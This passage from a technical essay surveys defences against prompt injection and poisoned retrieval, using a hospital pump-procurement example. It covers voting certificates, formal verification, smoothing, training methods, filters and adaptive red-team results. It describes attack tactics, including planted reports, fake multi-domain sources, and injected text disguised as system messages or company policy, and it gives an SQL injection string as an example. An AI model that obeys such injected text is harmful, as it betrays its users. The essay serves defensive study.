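Quan and colleagues' defence, RAGSentinel, measures how each document changes the internal state of a separate model and discards the outliers. In tests with one poisoned document in ten, attacks succeeded 3% to 11% of the time against RAGSentinel and 3% to 40% of the time against RobustRAG. RobustRAG did worst on HotpotQA, whose questions often require facts from several documents. However, RAGSentinel's filter reduced accuracy from 86% to 72% in one setting without an attack.

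RAGSentinel's proof requires that most documents be honest and that they produce measurably different changes from poisoned ones. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that not every false document will stand out. They also assume that the attacker cannot access the separate model, whereas RobustRAG's guarantee holds against an attacker who knows everything about the system. The later systems generally give better answers than RobustRAG, but their proofs depend on assumptions about language that are much harder to check than a vote count.

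### When many documents have one author

All these guarantees limit the number of corrupt documents, but one author can write many of them. The Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of websites, published 3.6 million articles in one year, according to Danshyna's *Don't ask ChatGPT*. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network aims to influence chatbots instead of persuading people directly. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that ten leading AI tools repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time (*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*).

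If a system retrieves ten pages about one of these claims and all ten belong to the network, the false answer wins unanimously. The inequality would then certify that changing any four pages could not overturn it.

The 33% comes from questions about the network's own claims, so it doesn't measure how often chatbot answers in general contain Russian propaganda. It also doesn't show that the number of articles was the cause. Few reliable outlets may have covered these stories, leaving chatbots little else to retrieve, so a much smaller network might have been as effective. In that case, counting votes differently would not help, because there would be few honest votes to count.

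The hospital could give one vote to each publisher instead of one to each document. RobustRAG can already put several documents in one prompt, but it groups them by adjacent search rank rather than by owner. Grouping by owner requires knowing who owns each document, and the competitor can register ten domains to look like ten owners. Endorsement by independent parties avoids this problem because the system decides in advance which parties count.

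Another approach treats close agreement as suspicious. *GuardRAG* (2026) groups similar documents and removes groups that look coordinated. It may miss an attack that uses only a few documents, and it may remove honest documents that agree closely. Seven hospitals that copied the same reassuring paragraph from the manufacturer's website could look like seven fake accounts run by a competitor. A vote would count the hospitals' copies as seven reports, even though only the manufacturer had examined the pump.

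The result also depends on how the model handles reports that don't mention faults. If the seven unremarkable reports don't, the model might reasonably answer "I don't know" for each. RobustRAG's keyword method excludes such answers from the count, so the competitor's two reports would then outnumber the technician's one.

### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

These defences bear on an older dispute about whether a system can be more reliable than its parts. *Agentic AI’s OODA Loop Problem*, a 2025 essay by Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier on the blog Schneier on Security, argues that AI agents need integrity because "we can't build reliable systems on unreliable foundations". A reader commented that people are unreliable too, yet shops and hospitals mostly work.

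John von Neumann had given the classical answer in 1956. A machine can be more reliable than its components if it has several of them do the same job and follows the majority, provided that they fail independently and not too often. Suppose each of nine reports has a 10% chance of being wrong, and all the wrong ones give the same answer. If the errors are independent, the chance that five or more are wrong is

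$$\sum_{i=5}^{9}\binom{9}{i}(0.1)^i(0.9)^{9-i} \approx 0.0009,$$

or less than one in a thousand. If all nine copied the same source, the chance is still 10%.

Raghavan and Schneier's claim is too strong as a general statement, because their own essay says that engineers used replication and decentralization to keep computer services available despite failures. But the claim is a fairly good fit for an AI system that reads the open web, because an attacker can make many sources fail together. RobustRAG's certificate doesn't assume independence and holds for any $k'$ corrupt documents, even if one person wrote them all. Independence matters when someone has to decide whether $k'$ should be two or ten.

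The ten answers also come from the same model. If it misreads a routine low-battery reminder as a fault, it may make that mistake with every report that mentions the reminder, and the wrong answer will then win the vote by a wide margin. Using several models would help only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

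## Proving a procedure correct for every input: fixed programs and neural networks

A vote over separate answers cannot correct a mistake that the model makes with every report. A proof that the procedure itself works for every input would rule out such mistakes. Leaving stored records aside, rule C5 sets the goal for a procedure $T$:

$$\text{for every input } u:\quad T(u) \text{ is valid, or } T \text{ rejects } u.$$

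Programmers have reached this goal for several kinds of fixed program. Each proof still takes something for granted.

### Queries, parsers and compilers

Suppose a ward's ordering program looks up prices in a database. The simplest code pastes whatever the nurse types between the quotation marks of a command such as `SELECT price FROM items WHERE name = '...'`. Someone who types `x' OR 'a'='a` closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every price in the table.

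A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the command with a placeholder, `WHERE name = ?`, and sends the typed text separately. The database parses the command before it uses the text, so no text can change the command's structure. "Valid" here means only that the database runs the command the programmer wrote, and this holds for every $u$.

The guarantee assumes that the database software keeps the two apart and that programmers use placeholders everywhere. It also ends at the database. If another program later pastes the stored text into a new command or a language model's prompt, the text can act as an instruction.

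Parsers, which turn raw bytes into fields that a program can use, have a more demanding specification. *EverParse* presents a framework that generates parsers, along with machine-checked proofs, from a description of a message format. The parsers are safe, so no input makes them write outside their memory. They are correct, so parsing a message recovers exactly what the sender encoded. They are also non-malleable: each message has only one representation in bytes, so nobody can re-encode it without changing its meaning. Project Everest's *3d*, the manual for one of the framework's tools, describes the validator, which checks whether an array of bytes contains a valid message and rejects it if not.

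According to a talk at the LangSec workshop, code from EverParse checks every network packet that passes through Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and rejects any that are malformed. The proof assumes that the format description is right, and the talk lists obtaining that description from published standards and existing code as a separate challenge. According to *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (2025), most industrial uses have involved fairly simple, flat formats, in which each field includes its type and length. The paper presents a new verified library for richer formats, including some that contain smaller copies of themselves.

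EverParse produces C code, which a compiler must translate into machine instructions. A compiler error could produce instructions that lack the properties proved for the C code. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that, for every source program, it either refuses to compile the program or produces machine code that behaves as the program requires.

There is unusually good evidence that this proof made a difference. Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. But CompCert had none of the bugs they found in the "middle end" of all the other compilers, the part that rearranges a program to make it faster, according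 to a passage from their paper quoted in the blog post *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019).

Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, explains on his blog that the team compiled the same programs with CompCert and other compilers and compared how the compiled programs behaved. They found some problems in CompCert, but no wrong code from the version that was current when they finished the paper. He adds that CompCert's proof relies on mathematical descriptions of C and the x86 processor, which someone has to check separately.

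### Two obstacles for a summariser

The model that writes the pump brief is harder to verify for two reasons. Nobody has a full specification of a good summary, and the network, with billions of parameters (the numbers set by training), is far larger than any that researchers can verify exactly. The hospital would need to solve both problems, because a proof requires a full specification and a way to verify that the network meets it.

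Parts of a specification are easy to write. For example, the brief must fit on one page, contain no web links and use only figures that appear in one of the reports. The hospital doesn't need to prove that the model always meets these requirements, because an ordinary program can check each brief the model produces.

A brief can meet all three conditions and still leave out the technician's warning. To prevent this, the specification would have to require the brief to mention every dangerous fault that a report describes. A formula for that requirement would have to define "dangerous", "fault" and "describes" for any English text, including text written to evade the definition. Language models are the only programs that come close to making such judgements, and a model used as the specification would also have to be verified.

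The parser's specification was hard to obtain, but engineers who disagree about a packet can consult the standard or check how existing software handles it. There is no such standard for the brief, and two competent buyers might disagree about whether an unconfirmed alarm fault belongs in its first paragraph.

### Verifying a network with two units

Research on neural network verification mostly avoids the first obstacle by choosing properties that fit in a formula. A network consists of units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds them up and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Here is a network with one input and two such units:

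$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad x \in [-1, 1].$$

Suppose we want to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. Interval bounds cover every value of $x$ in one pass by recording the smallest and largest possible result at each step. Since $x$ lies between −1 and 1, the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. $-x$ also lies between −1 and 1, so the second unit's output has the same range as the first's. Adding the two intervals gives $[0, 2]$.

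No input produces 2, because $x$ would have to be 1 for one unit and −1 for the other. The interval method does not rule out 2 because it treats the two units' inputs as unrelated. The range it computes always contains the true range, so it never proves a false property. It can still fail to prove a true one, as it does here. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) acknowledges that methods of this family "can make stupid mistakes" but says they work well in practice.

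Splitting the input at zero repairs the mistake:

- If $x$ is between −1 and 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs $-x$, so $y = -x$, which lies in $[0, 1]$.
- If $x$ is between 0 and 1, the first unit outputs $x$ and the second outputs 0, so $y = x$, which again lies in $[0, 1]$.

The true range is therefore $[0, 1]$, so $y$ never exceeds 1.5. If the property had been that $y$ never exceeds 0.5, the search would have found a counterexample such as $x = 1$.

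A unit is undecided if its input could be either positive or negative within the range under study. One split settled both units in this example because they share an input. In a larger network, each undecided unit may need its own split, and each split can double the number of cases, so $n$ undecided units may produce $2^n$ cases to check.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked with 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU units, so there could in principle be $2^{300}$ cases to check, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. They proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. In practice this means that every known method can take exponentially long on some networks, and most computer scientists doubt that any method can avoid this.

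Their tool usually avoids the worst case, however, because it splits a unit only when it has to, and it could ignore many units altogether. It proved, for example, that the system always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. That property was easy to specify because the networks' inputs are physical quantities such as speed and course. The networks were also small enough for the tool to handle.

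### How large a network can be

Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results for 13 tools. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. These are some of the networks:

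| Network | Parameters | Inputs that the property covers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety checks for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state of the system within set bounds |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | A region around paraphrases of a sentence |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight measurements |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | One image, with each pixel value changed by up to 1/255 |
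| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | One image, with between one pixel and all of them changed |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%. It bounds the values in a network with sloping lines instead of fixed intervals, which gives tighter bounds, and splits the problem where the bounds are still too loose. But nearly a third of the tasks came from the sentence classifier, and only 18 used VGG-16. VGG-16 was also the largest network in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), so the maximum network size didn't rise in a year. Mistral 7B, one of the models in the RobustRAG tests and small by current standards, has about fifty times as many parameters as VGG-16.

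Parameter counts also overstate the results, because difficulty depends on how much the input may vary. If only one pixel can change, most of VGG-16's units are probably decided from the start. The control-system properties hold for every state within the bounds, as C5 requires, but the image properties hold only close to one chosen picture. A network could satisfy all the image properties and still contain a backdoor that some other picture triggers.

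Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify than one would expect from their size. The competition's two vision transformers have only two or three layers, compared with dozens in language models, and their designers replaced one standard component with another to make verification easier. Both networks label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then makes more mistakes. Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way for the 2026 competition. The one with the most verified predictions labelled 83.5% of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66% would keep their correct label if each pixel value changed by up to 2/255. When the permitted change was four times as large, the same type of network labelled 57% correctly, and the tool could prove this for 35%. About 5%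 of the 60,000 tasks ran out of time, even though the networks were trained for verification and each task was allowed over 16 minutes.

The verification tools themselves have not been proved correct, as CompCert has. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One tool had 955 such errors, partly because of a last-minute bug, another had 94, and the winner had one. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with no recorded errors. However, the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. They can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they may miss a false proof if no other tool finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

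The network in the proof also differs from the network that runs, because many tools reason about exact real numbers while computers round every result. In earlier competitions, the judges allowed small violations of a property's limits to make up for rounding, so two tools could give opposite answers and both count as correct. The 2026 rules are stricter, but whether an input very close to a limit passes can still depend on the software that runs the network.

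### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network at all. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) credits the standard version to a 2019 paper by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter. A program adds random noise to an image many times, asks the classifier to label each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common label and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. The result cannot change if an attacker alters the image by less than the radius

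$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

The function $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value, and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses it. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$, because about 90% of the distribution lies below 1.28.

The formula works because an attacker who shifts the image also shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the label probabilities can change only slightly. In the worst case, a shift of length $r$ lowers the probability of the leading label to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma)$ and raises that of the runner-up to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + r/\sigma)$. These two probabilities are equal when $r = R$.

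Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, $\sigma$ is 0.5, and the labels have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Then $R = 0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64$. The attacker could change a single pixel value by almost 0.64. With the same $R$, an attacker who changed all 150,528 values of a VGG-16 image equally could change each by about 0.0017, less than half a step on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

The certificate applies to the majority label, not to the classifier's answer on a single copy, so getting the guarantee requires running the classifier many times for each image. It does not guarantee that the label is correct.

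The exact values of $p_A$ and $p_B$ are unknown, so in practice a program estimates them from samples. *Position* (2025) explains that the program uses a conservative lower bound for $p_A$ and an upper bound for $p_B$, which leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong. These bounds limit the radius even when every sample gets the same label. If 1,000 noisy copies all agree, the program can be 99.9% confident only that $p_A$ is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about $2.5\sigma$. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the radius rises to only $3.8\sigma$. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that certification usually requires tens to hundreds of thousands of samples per input, which it considers impractical for large models that read both images and text. It studies how the radius depends on the number of samples, with the aim of using fewer.

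### Certificates for language models

Smoothing for text removes or masks random tokens, because a word cannot be changed slightly in the way that a pixel can be made slightly brighter. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses a method from 2024 that deletes each token with probability $p_{\text{del}}$. The certificate covers a number of edits to the text, each of which inserts, deletes or replaces one token.

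The case of insertions is simple enough to work out here. Suppose an attacker inserts $r$ tokens. With probability $q = p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$, the random deletion happens to remove all of them, and the model sees just what it would have seen without the attack. In the remaining cases, the attacker may control the answer completely. The leading answer's probability is therefore at least $q\,p_A$, and the runner-up's is at most $q\,p_B + (1-q)$. The leading answer is sure to win if

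$$p_{\text{del}}^{\,r} > \frac{1}{1 + p_A - p_B}.$$

Even if the model always gives the same answer to the unaltered text, so that $p_A = 1$ and $p_B = 0$, the left side must exceed one half. Deleting 90% of the tokens then protects against at most 6 inserted tokens, and deleting 99% protects against at most 68. The hidden and visible text in Gibney's altered email were each roughly 120 tokens long, so after 99% deletion the model would have had to infer the email's meaning from one or two visible tokens.

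Among the other recent certificates, *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* covers a limited number of token edits. It classifies a request as safe or harmful, or abstains. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) covers token changes and image noise together, for detectors of unsafe content. *CluCERT* (2025) computes its radius on filtered text, so a hospital using it would also need to know how much an attacker could change the filter's output.

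*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) applies exact analysis, without random sampling, to single attention heads in a real language model. Attention heads determine how much each token draws on the others by comparing a "query" from one token with "keys" from all of them. If the query stays fixed, a program can calculate the worst case efficiently. If the query can also vary, the problem is NP-hard with as few as two tokens. Ataei tested a new method on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, one at a time. Its bounds were typically four to twenty times tighter than those of the older method behind α,β-CROWN. Tighter bounds matter because a loose bound doesn't show whether the model is fragile or the method is weak.

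| Source | Model size | Change covered | What the certificate limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladner and colleagues | 4,000 parameters | Any point in a region around paraphrases of a sentence | One of two labels |
| Ataei | One head at a time from a model with about 124 million parameters | Small shifts in the numbers that the head reads | How far the head's output can move |
| *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* | Any, at about 2,000 runs per input | A few inserted, deleted or replaced tokens | A label |
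| *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* | Any, with repeated runs | A limited number of token edits | Safe, harmful or abstain |
| *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* | Any, with repeated runs | Changes to the image, with the text left alone | The response to attacks hidden in images |

Smoothing works with a model of any size because it uses only the model's answers, so a larger model increases the compute required but doesn't change the proof. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* tries to replace most of the 2,000 runs with a substitute that takes less compute. Its guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over inputs, not for each one. This is a weakness if an attacker can search for inputs the substitute wrongly approves.

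The sentence classifier in the first row also shows that much of the specification problem remains even for a simple task. One of its two versions recognises when users ask whether they are talking to a machine. Its designers used programs to produce misspelled and reworded versions of each question, and a language model to turn each version into 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box that contained the results. The proof shows that the classifier labels every point in the box correctly. But some points in the box correspond to no sentence, and a rewording the programs didn't generate may lie outside it. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, which is much larger than the classifier.

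None of these certificates would help much with the pump brief. Smoothing counts answers, so free text causes the same trouble as in RobustRAG's vote, and reducing the brief to a label such as "fault" or "no fault" would lose the details the hospital wanted. The full title of the position paper on smoothing cited above includes the claim that certified robustness "does not (yet) imply model security". The main difficulty for the brief is that the mathematics works for small edits, such as changes to a few tokens, while the competitor can post a whole document and has no reason to stay within that limit, as with the planted report of several hundred tokens.

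### Can anyone write the specification?

An ambitious answer to the specification problem is to specify only safety, not quality. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes adding three parts to AI systems. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of harm, that anyone can check. The paper proposes requiring developers to demonstrate safety this way above certain levels of risk or capability, because critical infrastructure already has to meet strict standards.

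An AI system that controlled the infusion pump would suit this approach. The world model would describe the motor, the tube and the flow of medicine. The specification could be that the pump never delivers more than the prescribed dose. The verifier would only have to check the commands that reach the pump, however large the network that produced them, and nobody would need to define good medical judgement.

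Critics doubt that the approach extends to open-ended tasks. A misleading brief does harm by changing what the purchasing office believes, so the specification would need a formula for "does not mislead the reader". The world model would have to include both the reader and the actual condition of the pump, but if the hospital had a reliable model of the pump's condition, it wouldn't need the brief.

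Another objection is that a proof's conclusion is reliable only if its world model is accurate. CompCert's proof also depends on a model, but the processor it describes has a manual, and researchers could use Csmith to test the compiled code on real hardware. A hospital cannot run thousands of purchasing decisions to check its model of buyers. A list of forbidden outcomes will also miss harms that nobody thought of.

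Supporters can answer that the guarantee doesn't have to be absolute. A proof that harm is rare under stated assumptions is more than most AI systems have now, and people can examine and improve the assumptions. AI systems might also help write the specifications and world models, which people would then review. EverParse offers some encouragement, because its developers wrote formal descriptions of formats that had existed mainly in standards and old code. But packet formats already had precise rules. If a learned model supplies the meaning of "mislead", critics can fairly say that the proof leaves the hard part to that model.

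The two sides are closer than they seem on tasks where harm depends on measurable quantities, such as a dose or a payment. They disagree mainly about text, where the critics have the better case so far because none of the certificates above covers free text. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* claims only that its research directions could plausibly produce the guarantees it describes. With existing methods, the hospital could prove that its ordering software never buys a pump without two people's approval, but it could not prove that the brief those two people read was fair.

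## Testing a learned procedure against an attacker

The hospital can test the model that writes the brief, although it cannot prove that the brief is fair. Suppose its staff collect 3,000 reports on medical devices, have the model summarise each one, check every summary by hand and find no failures.

### What a test without failures proves

Let $p$ be the share of such reports on which the model fails. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

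$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 3,000 clean trials the bound is 0.1%. A service that summarises 10,000 reports a day could pass this test and still fail ten times a day. Getting the bound down to one failure a day would take 30,000 clean trials.

The bound applies only to reports like those in the test, and an attacker does not pick reports at random. If one wording in a billion makes the model fail, 3,000 ordinary reports will almost certainly miss it, but a competitor who finds that wording can use it in every post. More common weaknesses take no skill to find. If one attempt in a thousand works, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, and a competitor who can rent the same model can make those attempts in private.

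*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations with an automated attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from models, revising its methods as it went. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was a filter in ordinary code, which checked each response before the user saw it and let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. The formula's upper bound of 0.02% would be misleading here because the attacks were not independent, since later ones built on earlier ones, and a different attacker might use other methods. The hospital would probably learn more from reading the filter's code than from the results of the 15,000 attacks.

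### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

Developers train models to resist injected instructions. The instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024, ranks the parts of a prompt by authority, with documents at the bottom, and trains the model to follow the higher-ranked part when two conflict. StruQ puts special markers around the data and trains the model on documents containing planted instructions, with correct answers that don't follow them. SecAlign pairs each such document with two answers, one that does the user's task and one that follows the planted instruction, and trains the model to be more likely to give the first.

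All three methods rely on the network to learn where the boundary is. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) instead marks the boundary inside the network. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Normally the word "delete" gets the same embedding whether it comes from the user or from a forum post. ASIDE groups the numbers for each data token into pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that $(a, b)$ becomes $(-b, a)$. The software that assembles the prompt decides which tokens are data, so an attacker can't change a token's status by typing a marker.

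Zverev and colleagues then trained six models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on about 52,000 ordinary tasks that included no attacks. To measure separation, they placed an unrelated instruction either in the user's part of the prompt or in the data. A model scored well if it followed the instruction only when it came from the user. ASIDE raised the scores by 12 to 44 percentage points over the same models without the rotation, with little loss of general usefulness.

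The effect on attacks was less consistent. On one set of injections in ordinary text, the average success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. On another set it fell only from 45% to 36%, and it rose for one of the six models. The rotation seems to cause the improvement, because one ASIDE model obeyed injected text almost twice as often when the researchers gave that text unrotated embeddings.

ASIDE marks token privileges, so the claim in Raghavan and Schneier's essay on Schneier on Security that "no mechanism exists to mark token privileges" in language models is fair only for ordinary models. Bhattarai and Vu's more careful theorem covers systems that recognise instructions by content alone, so it doesn't cover ASIDE. They define full separation as requiring that the mark come from an authenticated channel, that the system be able to check it before acting, and that text marked as data never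 trigger an operation reserved for instructions. ASIDE can take its mark from an authenticated channel, but it doesn't guarantee that text marked as data will never trigger such an operation, because the later layers of the network are still a learned function. Some attacks still succeed. Zverev and colleagues also tested ASIDE only on single exchanges, using standard sets of attacks that nobody had designed to defeat it.

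### Filters that detect or remove injected text

A filter examines a document before the main model uses it. Most filters are small classifiers, trained on harmless text and known attacks, that block whatever resembles an attack. Others use a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. DataSentinel tells a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the document that follows. If the model fails to repeat the key, the document probably contains an instruction. MELON runs an agent a second time but replaces the user's request with a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from an injected instruction.

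Some filters remove the suspicious passage from a document and keep the rest. *MINE* (2026) describes one and tests it against an attacker who knows exactly how it works. The attacker plants two on-topic instructions at opposite ends of a document. The attack succeeded 4.8% of the time on one set of questions and 23.2% on a harder variant. Since the filter's own designers devised the attack, an outsider with more time might do better.

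The technician's report could also cause a false alarm. A filter that removes instructions from documents could delete "Stop using this pump immediately," which is the most important sentence in the ten reports.

### The Attacker Moves Second

Most developers of these defences tested them on fixed lists of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed to get past a particular defence. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

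In all their attacks, the attacker proposes texts, scores how the defended system responds, revises the most promising texts and repeats the process. In the search version, a language model suggests the revisions and another model grades the results from 1 to 10. In the reinforcement-learning version, the attacking model also updates its weights after each round of scores. The team tried an attack based on the target model's internal calculations against one defence, but considers such attacks unreliable for language models. The team also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

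Ten of the 12 defences are meant to stop prompt injection:

| Defence | Method | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the document | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Training | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detectors | Over 90% each |
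| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Second run | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against Meta SecAlign. The other two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get a model to break its rules. Adaptive attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers.

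Many successful texts presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before doing the user's task. Others imitated system messages. Detectors had trouble with text that looked like a routine company policy, because blocking it would also block a lot of legitimate office mail.

Nasr and colleagues say the rates for different defences aren't comparable, because they kept each defence's original test where possible. They also gave their attackers generous conditions, such as letting the search attack use a detector's confidence scores, which few outsiders could see. The contestants had less information, but together they beat every scenario. On a subset that both attempted, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the contestants, collectively, 100%. These rates don't predict what would happen to the hospital's brief, where the attacker would be a competitor with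 one forum account rather than 500 people competing for prizes. They do show that the near-zero rates on fixed attacks were a poor guide to how the defences would perform against a determined attacker.

Zhan and colleagues had already found the same problem. In their study, cited in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of the eight defences tested. *Beyond Pattern Matching* concludes that a defence should combine detectors that work in unrelated ways, so that an attacker has to evade all of them at once. This is plausible, but Nasr and colleagues also got past combinations of guardrails.

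Other papers have changed what they test or claim. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports results for both fixed and adaptive attacks. On a small Qwen model, the highest attack success rate, averaged over several defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a new training method, claims resistance only to fixed attacks. Its adaptive test gave the attacking program no feedback it could learn from, and the paper does not treat the attack's failure as evidence of safety.

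CaMeL and similar systems, which put their controls outside the model, need adaptive tests too. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a procedure in which the attacker knows the policy, forges labels where possible and tries to persuade users to approve bad values. According to the paper, it is an open question whether these systems would withstand a strong attack of this kind.

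### Success rates in 2026

Both models and attackers have improved a good deal since Nasr and colleagues' study. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, used 16 agents in eight teams that shared notes and their best attempts. The agents could make up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. They tried to make the model call a tool unrelated to the user's request, such as one that records someone's blood pressure when the user wanted to book a tutoring session.

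When the attacking agents ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash, they did not succeed against Google's Gemini 4 Argon in any of the 100 scenarios within 150 attempts. From that result, the formula for clean tests would give an upper bound of 3%. When the agents ran on Argon itself, they succeeded against the same target in 13% of the scenarios within 150 attempts and 34% within 320.

Developers publish their own results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the card for Claude Opus 5, and VentureBeat has covered the card for Opus 4.6. According to TechFeed, the benchmark in the Opus 5 card has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Anthropic developed it with the security company Gray Swan and with British and American government institutes. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models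 had scored close to the maximum.

| Model and test | Attempts allowed | Attack success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, joint benchmark | 1 | 0.2% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5, joint benchmark | 15 | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Muse Spark, joint benchmark | 15 | 16.5% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, joint benchmark | 15 | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
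| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Gemini 4 Argon, agent swarm | 320 | 34% | Kurakin and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, agent swarm | 320 | 90% | Kurakin and colleagues |
| GLM-5.3, agent swarm | 320 | 99% | Kurakin and colleagues |

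The table's results for Opus 5 and Argon come from different tests, so the 17-fold gap between them does not measure how much safer Opus 5 is. The joint benchmark uses a fixed collection of attacks, while the swarm wrote new ones for each model. Kurakin and colleagues report that stored attacks from a Gray Swan contest also succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. In addition, the swarm's goals were harmless, so training to refuse harmful actions could not protect a model, and the researchers had switched off Google's protections outside the model.

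Tests also measure success differently. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each browser environment and reported that 1.4% of all attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with its improved safeguards. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a 63% success rate against the same model after 100 attempts, from a Gray Swan test that counts whether any attempt succeeds. In that test, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of 100 would almost always succeed, so the model must resist some attacks much better than others. The single-attempt rate is therefore not enough to calculate the rate for 100 attempts.

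Attack success rates may differ between model versions because the test changed. No attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in coding tests, but VentureBeat reports that 7.03% of single attempts succeeded against the later Opus 4.8, or 2.09% with safeguards. The newer model may be worse at resisting attacks, or it may have faced a better attacker.

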